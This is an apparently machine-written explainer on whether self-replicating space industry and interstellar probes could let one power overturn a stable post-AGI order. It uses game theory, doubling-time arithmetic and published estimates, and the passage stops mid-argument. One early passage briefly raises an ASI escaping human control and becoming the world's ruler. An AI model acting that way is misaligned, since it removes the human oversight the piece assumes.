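# Could a race for space resources break a settled world order after AGI?

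## What is a settled post-AGI order, and what would count as breaking it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) borrow a stricter test, under which AGI must outperform at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people, perhaps by as much as we exceed frogs or fieldmice, a comparison from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The step from AGI to ASI could be short, because AI that does research can help build its own successor. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research done by AI to compress a century of technical progress, including the development of spacecraft and self-building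 factories, into a decade or less.

Many accounts of the world after AGI end in a settled order, an arrangement of power that is expected to last, with no actor able or willing to overturn it. One ruler might govern everyone, several powers might hold one another in check, or a treaty might bind them. Such an order might not survive once machines that copy themselves can claim the solar system and the stars, since whoever expands first or fastest could gain a lead that nobody else can close. The economist Robin Hanson raised the problem in 1998 with a model of settlers racing between the stars. Forecasters returned to it in 2025 and 2026, including MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, and the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2040* has a supplement on governing space.

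### Three pictures of a lasting order

The single controller is called a singleton in this literature. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single top-level decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone, or a moral code that has spread everywhere and enforces itself. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, which might then be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every challenge from within. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two routes to a global government. One country or coalition could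 outgrow the rest of the world combined, or the major powers, frightened by the pace of change, could agree to stronger common institutions.

Neither route guarantees that the ruler stays in place. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that a state that wins an AI race may fail to stay internally stable, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an ASI that escaped human control might become the ruler. Under Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies exist within reach of Earth. A world government that lets colonists leave and govern themselves therefore gives up the property that was supposed to make it permanent.

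In a balance of power, several states (or companies, or AI systems) are each strong enough that no other can dominate them. Nuclear deterrence is the familiar example, and it works partly because each side can count the other's missiles. AI is much harder to count. Rendall and colleagues argue that rivals would disagree about who was ahead and fear a sudden shift, setting off a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. But they also report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even ASI would struggle to overcome, and that other analysts expect spies to make any lead brief.

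One proposed remedy is to build restrictions into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using them for "balance of power guarantees", assurances that no state's AI development will significantly change the balance among the major states. According to the paper, rapid AI progress could still upset the balance even under an agreement that had solved every other risk, including loss of control.

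The third picture is a treaty. In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Treaties might also be harder to break after AGI than they are now. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two nations that build their automated armies to obey an agreement, or that hand enforcement to a third party's "treaty bots". They point out that such an agreement could persist even if both sides came to regret it. That is a strong form of stability, but only for the matters the treaty covers.

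These pictures overlap. A treaty with good enough enforcement is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and a balance of power may need a treaty to maintain it. Each implies that nobody will overturn the arrangement. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this claim precise.

### When does an order hold?

An order is stable if no actor can gain by departing from it while all the others carry on as before. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. An order can be stable even if it is unfair or everyone would prefer a different one. Defection means breaking an agreement or a restraint for one's own gain. Here, that means expanding into space earlier or faster than agreed.

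Suppose two powers, A and B, must each choose to restrain themselves or expand. The numbers below are invented and show only how each side ranks the outcomes. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A expands, B restrains | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A restrains, B expands | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both expand | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

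In a prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or expand. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by expanding. If B expands, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by expanding. A does better by expanding whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both expand and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. A promise of mutual restraint is unstable here, even if both sides made it sincerely.

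In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill applies the prisoner's dilemma to the United States and China, each of which could secretly accelerate its AI development to try to leapfrog the other. He expects that spying would realistically expose an acceleration quickly, making this a repeated game in which cooperation is much easier. He applies the same reasoning to limits on new power stations, with each side matching the other's restraint, and also suggests agreements to leave unclaimed space resources alone for now.

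Suppose each power answers any defection by expanding in every later round, and let *d* be the weight a power gives to the next round relative to the present one. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *d*). A single defection brings 4 at once and 2 in each later round, for a total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as defection only if *d* is at least one half. The value of *d* depends both on patience and on the chance that there will be a next round in which the injured side can still retaliate. If the first expansion wins a lead that nobody can close, there is no such round, so *d* falls towards zero and the powers are back in the single-shot dilemma.

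The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in ranking mutual restraint above expanding alone. It describes space reasonably well if waiting loses little. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a year's delay shrinks the volume we could ever reach by about one part in 5 billion, so even a tiny improvement in spacecraft would justify the wait. Sharing may also sacrifice little. MacAskill remarks, of the gains from superintelligence, that 80 per cent of a very large pie is far more desirable than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

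Restraint is stable in the stag hunt, but so is mutual expansion, since nobody wants to be the only one holding back. Which one results depends on trust. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and expansion is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should restrain when *p* is above one half. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 1 to −7, A needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of B. An expansion that gives permanent dominance lowers that payoff in the same way, so a power that would happily wait if its rival did too becomes unwilling to risk waiting alone.

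Good monitoring might be enough in a stag hunt, because each side wants to hold back as long as it knows the other is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring helps only if somebody can punish or physically stop the defector.

A settled order is harder to keep with more players. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats a world of several AGIs as something like a prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt with many participants. It conjectures, but does not prove, that if even one AGI has no reason to prefer peace to seizing power, every equilibrium involves some conflict. If the conjecture applies to space, restraint that suits both superpowers could still fail because of one company with a launch site.

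### Why space tests the order

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (Haynes, Lide and Bruno 2016, *CRC Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*). At Earth's distance, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory. Earth therefore receives roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts across the area of its disc, or about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Human civilisation uses about 12 trillion watts by Ord's estimate, less than a thousandth of what Earth receives.

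Beyond the Sun the quantities grow faster than intuition can follow. Ord's estimates, rounded, run as follows.

| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of the sunlight Earth intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |
| All the stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

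The last row covers the reachable universe, the part that a ship leaving now could ever reach, given that space is expanding. At the limit of light speed its radius is 16.5 billion light years. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies inside it, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, while MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies. Ships travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. None of these galaxies has an owner, which is why writers on the subject speak of a cosmic commons, the unclaimed matter and energy beyond Earth, open to whoever arrives.

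An order balanced on Earth's resources may not stay balanced once someone uses resources from space. If two powers each command half of everything on Earth, and one of them starts collecting a thousandth of the Sun's output, it would have about two million times as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on the planet. Its rival's half of the Earth would be negligible by comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that a country or company could come to dominate the others without military action, and even without making them poorer in absolute terms. Their historical parallel is Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and which still draws much of its power from that land.

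The amount of resources in space would not by itself upset the balance, though, because if both powers expanded at the same pace, each would still hold half of a total billions of times larger. The danger is first-mover advantage, the gain from starting earlier rather than from having more resources or better technology. If a latecomer can catch up, the balance on Earth may carry over into space fairly intact, but if not, a gap of a few years could decide how everything in the table above is divided.

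Breaking an agreement is different from overturning the arrangement of power. A state that launches one small probe ahead of schedule has defected, but the balance of power may be unchanged. A mining company that grows until no government can restrain it has overturned the order, and may have broken no rule. The second case is a real possibility because there are so few rules. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes the international framework as sparse and out of date, with its main treaty in force since 1967. An order run by a single controller breaks when a colony or subordinate escapes its control, while a balance of power breaks when one side's holdings let it dominate the rest, regardless of what anyone had promised.

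Jordan Stone, who writes on the governance of space, divides the struggle for the long-term future into contests for Earth, the solar system and the stars. If nobody wins the contest for Earth, through superintelligence or self-replicating industry, the rivals compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, for other star systems. In a settled order, the contest for Earth is over, either because one side won or because the powers agreed to a draw, and only the contests for the solar system and the stars remain.

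The contests within the solar system and beyond it differ because of distance. A signal takes minutes or hours to cross the solar system, so a rival that spots an expansion there can in principle respond in time to matter. A rival would have no such chance with expansion to the stars. Self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local material and send them on, could leave in one short burst and settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, as 80,000 Hours describes, and nobody could easily call them back. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) observes that if an aggressor took an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out. Repeated dealings can keep two wary powers honest only if each learns of a betrayal in time to respond, which is not possible between galaxies.

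## How quickly could self-replicating machines claim the solar system and the stars?

Self-replicating machines would multiply as bacteria do, doubling in number at a fixed interval (the doubling time) for as long as material and energy last. How soon they could fill the solar system depends more on the doubling time than on anything else.

Growing from a mass *m* to a mass *M* takes log₂(*M*/*m*) doublings. Suppose the first factories weigh 10⁹ kilograms, or a million tonnes, and keep growing until they have used up Mercury, which weighs roughly 10²³ kilograms. That is a 10¹⁴-fold increase, or about 46 doublings.

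| Doubling time | Time to grow from 10⁹ kg to 10²³ kg |
|---|---|
| One month | 4 years |
| One year | 46 years |
| Five years | 230 years |
| 70 years (growth of 1 per cent a year) | 3,200 years |

The size of the first factory matters much less. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a NASA sketch of a lunar factory that would grow from a seed of 100 tonnes. Starting with that seed instead of a million tonnes, which is ten thousand times heavier, adds only 13 doublings. The machines' total mass would remain tiny compared with Mercury's until near the end. After 23 of the 46 doublings, it would be about a ten-millionth of the planet's mass.

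Much of the literature concerns a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. Estimates of the time needed to build one range from decades to millennia, mostly because they assume different doubling times. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) estimates that construction would probably take much more than 1,000 years. It also cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's expectation that growth of about 1 per cent a year would reach such a scale in 3,000 to 4,000 years, which agrees with the last row of the table.

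Machines also wear out, which lowers the growth rate by the share lost each year. If factories build their own weight in new machines every five years but lose a tenth of their stock each year, they grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 20, and double in seven years instead of three and a half. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers a settlement that adds 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year. Wear lengthens the build from 9 years to about 13. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches its target, because old equipment fails too fast.

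### Taking Mercury apart

The estimate of decades comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old and large universe shows no sign of other civilisations. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether humans could send machines to every galaxy within reach, since if we could, others could have done it long ago. They made two assumptions about future technology, that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, including making things that copy themselves, and that machines will be able to do any task people can.

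Their plan needs a great deal of energy, so it begins with a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A complete sphere there has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Lifting the whole planet clear of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but the builders begin with almost none of the Sun's output, so they have to work up to it in a loop:

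1. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury supplies the first power.
2. A tenth of the available energy throws material off the planet, at nine megajoules per kilogram. Mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers, could do the throwing.
3. Half of the material is good enough for collectors. Factories need five years to turn it into collectors and place them in orbit.
4. The new collectors beam a third of the energy they catch back to Mercury, where it lifts more material.

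The loop is powerful because sunlight is so strong at Mercury's distance, where a square kilometre of collector catches about 9 billion watts. After losses, 300 million watts go into lifting material, enough to raise a million tonnes a year. The usable half of that makes about 135 square kilometres of new collector. Each collector can therefore power the lifting of enough material for another collector its size in under three days, and nearly all of the time is spent waiting for the factories. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

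The five-year wait is a guess. With that wait and the same constants, a simplified continuous version of the loop takes about 36 years, slightly longer than the original estimate. It takes 10 years if the wait is one year, 63 if it is ten, and 112 if it is twenty. So for waits of up to twenty years, the loop finishes within about a century, provided it works at all. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) estimates that a far smaller project, a swarm made on Mars to power Earth, would take about fifty years from the first launch.

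It is harder to tell whether the loop works, because the calculation covers energy and collectors but not the machinery. In the last four years of the process, mines, launchers and refineries would have to handle around 8 × 10²² kilograms a year. If the machinery can process its own mass in a day, it would need less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If processing its own mass takes a year, a quarter of the planet would first have to be turned into machinery.

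Heat is a more serious omission. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about cooling Mercury's core but do not count the heat from the work itself. In their plan, only a tenth of the energy lifts material. If the other nine-tenths turned into heat at the planet during those last four years, each square metre of Mercury's surface would have to shed more than 25 times as much power as a square metre of the Sun's surface does, and nothing could work there. The builders might avoid this by refining the ore in orbit and letting the cargo carry heat away. A kilogram of rock warmed by 100 degrees carries away about 1 per cent of the energy needed to lift it, so the launchers would have to waste no more than a few per cent of their energy.

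They could also use less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg expect real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Excluding the struts, a full swarm of iron film that thin would use only a thousandth of the planet, which would eliminate ten doublings and most of the heat.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that all the energy a civilisation collects must eventually leave as waste heat. A finished swarm that caught all of the Sun's light at Mercury's distance, and radiated the heat from there, would run at about 360 °C, hot enough to melt lead. Keeping the machinery cooler would require radiators farther out, which take more material. A complete swarm would also leave Earth in the dark unless its builders kept a gap open along the plane of Earth's orbit.

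### Launching the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg separate the replicator, which lands and copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rocket that stops it. They give the replicator a mass of 30 grams and justify this small mass by analogy with seeds. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered device that builds a large factory for making more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself.

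The kinetic energy of a moving probe is (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At half the speed of light, γ − 1 is about 0.155, so a bare 30-gram replicator carries 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, the energy of a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb. A 500-tonne replicator carries 7 × 10²¹ joules, about 18 years of human energy use on Ord's estimate.

Stopping a probe is much harder than launching it, because the probe has to carry its braking fuel. To stop from speed *v*, it needs a launch mass equal to its landing mass multiplied by exp(artanh(*v*/*c*)/*w*), where *c* is the speed of light and *w* is the speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of *c*. For a fission rocket, *w* is only about 0.04, so a probe that must stop from half the speed of light needs a launch mass about a million times its landing mass. Landing the 30 grams therefore requires launching 31 tonnes.

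Armstrong and Sandberg consider four kinds of probe. Three brake with fission, fusion or antimatter rockets. The other has no rocket and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow down relative to the distant galaxies around it. They assume the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launchers, probably long electromagnetic guns, waste half of it.

| Braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
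|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title is the figure for the slowest of the 30-gram cases. The rest of civilisation could keep running, since a small share of the swarm could supply the same energy over a longer time. Armstrong and Sandberg think that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there would cut the energy by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

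On arrival, the replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, build its own swarm and send probes to all the stars of that galaxy almost at once. Nearly every star within reach would be two or three generations of machines away from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go straight to their targets, rather than hopping from star to star like the settlers in most earlier models, so the time to claim a galaxy is mostly travel time.

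They name two assumptions as the most fragile, the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. The results depend exponentially on both. If the fission engine extracts half as much energy from its fuel as they assume, the launch mass rises from 31 tonnes to about 9,500, though the launch would still take only about six days. Dust could be a bigger problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must leave for one to reach the farthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the number becomes about 7 × 10¹⁴ for each of those galaxies. They concede that reaching beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours would then be problematic.

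Dust inside the Milky Way may also rule out launching straight from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside our galaxy (a thousand parsecs is about 3,300 light years). The main launch would then come thousands of years after the first ship leaves the solar system. They treat this delay as trivial, and it is on the timescale of galaxies, but it would be a long time for any government.

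The 30-gram replicator is the most optimistic number in the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg show that its instructions would fit into a few grams, but they say much less about how it would run the intelligence needed to follow those instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Hein (2016) projected existing electronics forward to 2050 and calculated that a computer matching a high estimate of the human brain's power would need 40 tonnes of processors, 100 tonnes of solar cells, 100 tonnes of radiators and 20 tonnes of other equipment. A probe with better hardware, or one that grew its computers after landing, could be much lighter. If Hein's total of 260 tonnes were right, the fission launch would take roughly 500 years.

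The probes might also no longer work after so long. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether a real device could survive the journey and then keep making good copies of copies. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives the usual answer, that expansion continues as long as machines replicate faster than they fail. Random failure is easy to overcome. If causes other than dust disabled all but one probe in a thousand, the builders could launch a thousand times as many, and the six hours would become about 250 days. Extra copies would not help against a flaw that every probe shares, but copying errors would have less chance to build up over only two or three generations.

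We see no self-replicating machines from other civilisations, which may be evidence that spreading them through space is harder than it looks. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, modelled waves of such machines spreading between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light. If the waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one starting point per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half of the universe by now. Kipping treats the absence of these machines as a limit on how many civilisations ever launched aggressive probes, but it would also fit a universe in which civilisations are common and the machines do not work.

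### Probes that copy themselves on the way

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes are inert for most of the journey, which could last billions of years. *Relativistic Colonization*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that probes instead gather matter from the space around them and replicate without stopping. By the time it arrived, a single probe would have become a wave of probes wide enough to claim every star in a galaxy at once.

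The gain from self-copying comes in the last stage, after a probe reaches a galaxy. An inert probe must build up its industry there and send out a second generation, and crossing a galaxy as large as the Milky Way takes at least 100,000 years. The essay describes a hypothetical self-copying probe that leaves about ten thousand years later at the same speed. By the time it arrived, the inert probe's descendants could have spread over a radius of 20,000 light years at best, so the later probe would take most of the galaxy. The probes might also carry researchers, artificial or human, who improved the engines in flight. The first to launch would therefore not necessarily win.

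A commenter on the essay objected that matter in space is almost at rest, so a probe must bring it up to its own speed before using it. At 99 per cent of light speed, even a perfect engine that turned matter wholly into light and fired it backwards would burn about 13 kilograms for every kilogram it gained. The essay's author replied that probes could stop for supplies rarely enough to keep their average speed above 90 per cent of light speed. They would then fall behind any inert probe that never stopped. Over a billion light years, slowing from 99 to 90 per cent of light speed adds about 100 million years to the journey, far more than the 100,000 or so saved by arriving everywhere at once. The proposal therefore depends on engines that can refuel almost without slowing down, and nobody has designed one.

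### How far the machinery had come by late 2026

No machine yet builds a complete copy of itself from raw material. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argued that the necessary technologies were emerging, citing electric motors that Ellery's group had 3D-printed and that could potentially be made from materials found on the Moon and asteroids. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes 19 simple machines that could together copy themselves from a supply of eight kinds of block, but demonstrates them only in computer simulation.

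Factories on Earth have moved a little way towards self-replication. On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, or one every ten minutes according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). The slogan was "robots build robots", and Kanchwala (2026) reported in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that in the current phase the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. Car makers were also trying out humanoid robots, though a headline that August read *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

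SpaceX told investors before its stock market listing in June 2026 that it intended to build factories on the Moon. The factories would make AI satellites from lunar material and launch them with a mass driver, the device that Armstrong and Sandberg suggest for Mercury. The chips would still come from Earth (Osmonbekov 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). On 7 November NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion of work carrying equipment to a planned lunar base. NASA plans to install power, cargo and communications systems between 2029 and 2032, and expects the base to be fit for long stays only after that.

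A factory that needs even one part from Earth, such as its chips, can grow only as fast as deliveries of that part arrive. If imports made up a millionth of the machines' mass, growing to 10²³ kilograms would take 10¹⁷ kilograms of imports, or a hundred trillion tonnes. The exponential growth calculation applies only once the machines can make all their own parts, including the chips and the equipment that makes them.

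Turyshev estimates that a pilot plant making 100 tonnes of goods a year from local material would cut ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, after three years of setup, and would still import some of its inputs. Turyshev considers such pilots credible within 10 to 20 years with sustained investment, and expects an industry that can broadly renew itself to take several more decades.

Those are estimates for research at roughly today's pace. If AI speeds up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the design work that accounts for most of the decades in Turyshev's estimate could shrink to a few years. The first factory would still have to travel through space, start up and be shown capable of making all of its own parts before the doublings could begin.

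## Could a head start in the solar system overturn the balance on Earth?

Whoever first owns factories in space that can make all their own parts might outgrow everyone else without attacking anybody. MacAskill warns that a temporary technological lead could become a permanent material lead in this way. Writers on AI call a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others a decisive strategic advantage.

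Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says the uncertain step in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is how much of the solar system a leading country could take. If a country with 60 per cent of world output ended up with 60 per cent of the solar system, the balance of power would not change, but if it could take more than 90 per cent, expansion would overturn the balance. Davidson leaves the question open. Jordan Stone, who distinguishes the contests for Earth, the solar system and the stars, thinks the first mover would have a large advantage in the solar system and might end up controlling the Sun's energy alone.

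### What a lead is worth

Suppose two powers start with factories of the same mass *S*, which doubles every *T* years, but one power starts *L* years before the other. After *t* years the leader has *S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) and the follower has *S* × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*). The ratio doesn't depend on *t*, so the leader always has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much as the follower, even as the gap in tonnes grows. When the material runs out, both stop growing, and the leader keeps the share it has by then.

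| Doubling time | Leader's multiple after a one-year head start | Leader's share when the material runs out |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4,096 | 99.98% |
| Six months | 4 | 80% |
| One year | 2 | 67% |
| Five years | 1.15 | 53% |

A one-year lead is therefore close to total victory if doubling takes a month, but barely noticeable if it takes five years. The researcher Carl Shulman used the monthly case in an interview. He imagined that by the time other powers had the technology, robots loyal to the first mover would already be on the Moon and all the asteroids.

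A power that begins with twice as many factories as its rival is one doubling time ahead, so a larger start has the same effect as an earlier one. This gives a rough answer to Davidson's question. A country with 60 per cent of world output starts with 1.5 times as much as everyone else combined. To finish with 90 per cent, it needs nine times as much. That is six times its starting ratio, which requires a lead of about 2.6 doubling times. The lead would be 11 weeks if factories double monthly, but 13 years if they double every five years.

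A follower with better machines can catch up. Growing from a million tonnes to the mass of Mercury, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, takes about 48 doublings. If the leader doubles every year, a follower that starts a year late will catch up by the end if it doubles every 357 days instead of every 365. If the leader doubles every month, growth takes only about four years, and a follower that starts a year late would have to double every 23 days. A slightly better design can therefore make up for a year's head start when machines double slowly, but the follower needs a much better one when they double quickly.

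### Stone's figures

Stone thinks somebody could begin building a Dyson swarm between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI arrives. In Stone's scenario, AI transforms the space industry after 2030, and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them starts making solar collectors from the material it mines and uses their power to mine more. Its equipment and its control of the best asteroids put it about five years ahead, and nobody can catch up.

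Stone estimates that the leader would have about 80 times its initial collector area four years after this loop starts, and about 150 times after five years. If the leader had spent $500 million to start the loop, a rival joining four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A large government could afford that, but if the leader kept up the same pace for another four years, catching up would cost $3.2 trillion. Stone adds that making and launching so many collectors might take too long however much the rival spent.

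Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the swarm doubles about every eight and a half months, because existing collectors keep powering the lifting of new material while the factories work. Stone has also described the five years they allow for making a collector as "essentially the doubling time", but a swarm that doubled only every five years would grow by a factor of 1.7 in four years, not 80.

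Stone also calculates that a leader could have about five times as much energy as the follower after about 36 years, near the end of construction. At these doubling times, a fivefold gap means a lead of only about a year and a half. Stone thinks the leader could then destroy the follower, perhaps with lasers or missiles, but admits it is unclear exactly how. Five to one might not be enough if defending a swarm takes much less energy than attacking one. Stone also concedes that the owner of a swarm run by AGI would have reason to fear a superintelligence on Earth, so energy alone may not decide the contest.

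Stone's claim that a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would produce 700 million times Earth's energy looks wrong. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts. Humanity uses about 17 trillion watts, according to *Which occurs first*, a forum post about a bet on Dyson spheres. The true multiple is therefore about 22 billion, some 30 times Stone's figure. It would still be about 7 billion if the collectors turned only a third of the light into usable power. If Stone meant the sunlight that reaches Earth, the multiple would be about 2 million, far below Stone's figure.

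The correction strengthens Stone's case. A leader would overtake Earth's energy use long before it had built a thousandth of a swarm. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, about 6,000 square kilometres of collectors converting a third of the light would produce as much power as humanity now uses. Starting from one square kilometre and doubling every eight and a half months, the leader would reach that area in about nine years. Until then, the rest of the world would have more energy than the leader and could still try to stop it. Earth's economy would probably be growing quickly too, so the leader would take longer to overtake it.

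### Could anyone get a head start?

One commenter on Stone's post agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive, and concluded that it therefore wouldn't occur. Anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could presumably also build it on Earth, and would fall too far behind to catch up by waiting. The commenter compared holding back for a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. On this view, every capable power would start at about the same time, and the balance on Earth would carry over into space.

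Stone replied that a country trailing on Earth could still move into space first. It might already have mines and factories there, or its rivals might be too busy surviving to spare the resources. It might also spend more on space than anyone else thought sensible.

The commenter's argument is weakest in a settled order whose members have agreed to wait. A defector's lead would then be the time its rivals took to notice and respond. With a six-month lead and capacity doubling every year, the defector would have 1.4 times a rival's industrial capacity, an advantage that a slightly better design could cancel. If capacity doubled every month, it would have 64 times as much. The others could protect themselves by keeping a reserve of factories ready to launch, 64 times larger than anything a defector was likely to send up unnoticed, but that reserve would look very much like preparation for a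 race.

Without an agreement, the size of the gap depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader's technology. RAND, an American research institute, describes two views. In one, rivals invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI wears away. In the other, AGI lets the leader secure its position permanently. Davidson tentatively expects a lot of copying. Most of the world's factories and industrial workers are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would make money by directing production in places such as Germany. The first self-copying robots would then be spread across many countries.

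A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong expected much less copying. The commenter argued that once AIs do all the important research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to get near them, and that stopping AIs from leaking would be easier than stopping a whole industry of people. The commenter concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. That is a big condition, because the nation's neighbours would have strong reasons to do one or the other.

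Stone suggests that a first mover might escape attack by going unnoticed. An early swarm would need the same mines and solar panels as an ordinary asteroid-mining business, and telescopes on Earth have trouble finding small objects. Stone is only about 20 per cent sure that this could work, and thinks it would not work for long. Another commenter was more sceptical, arguing that most of the necessary technology does not exist and that developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

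Rivals would also see the launches, but they would have more trouble agreeing on what the machines were for. A company could say for years that its panels only powered its mines, and it might be telling the truth. If its operation doubled in size every month, it would grow eightfold during a three-month argument over the evidence.

Stone argues that if an intelligence explosion came closer to 2060 than to 2030, companies might already have built a large industry on the Moon or the asteroids. Its owners would have an enormous head start when the technology for rapid growth arrived.

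### Would growth on Earth settle the matter first?

Stone thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that the contest for Earth settles the long-term future, and about a 30 per cent chance that the contest for the solar system does. Davidson guesses that growth on Earth alone could produce a decisive strategic advantage, in which case the contest for the solar system might add little. Stone replied that this was possible.

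Davidson's argument depends on accelerating growth. Over the past century or so, countries have grown at roughly constant rates, and two countries growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would do the work of people and produce more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. Davidson models this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant.

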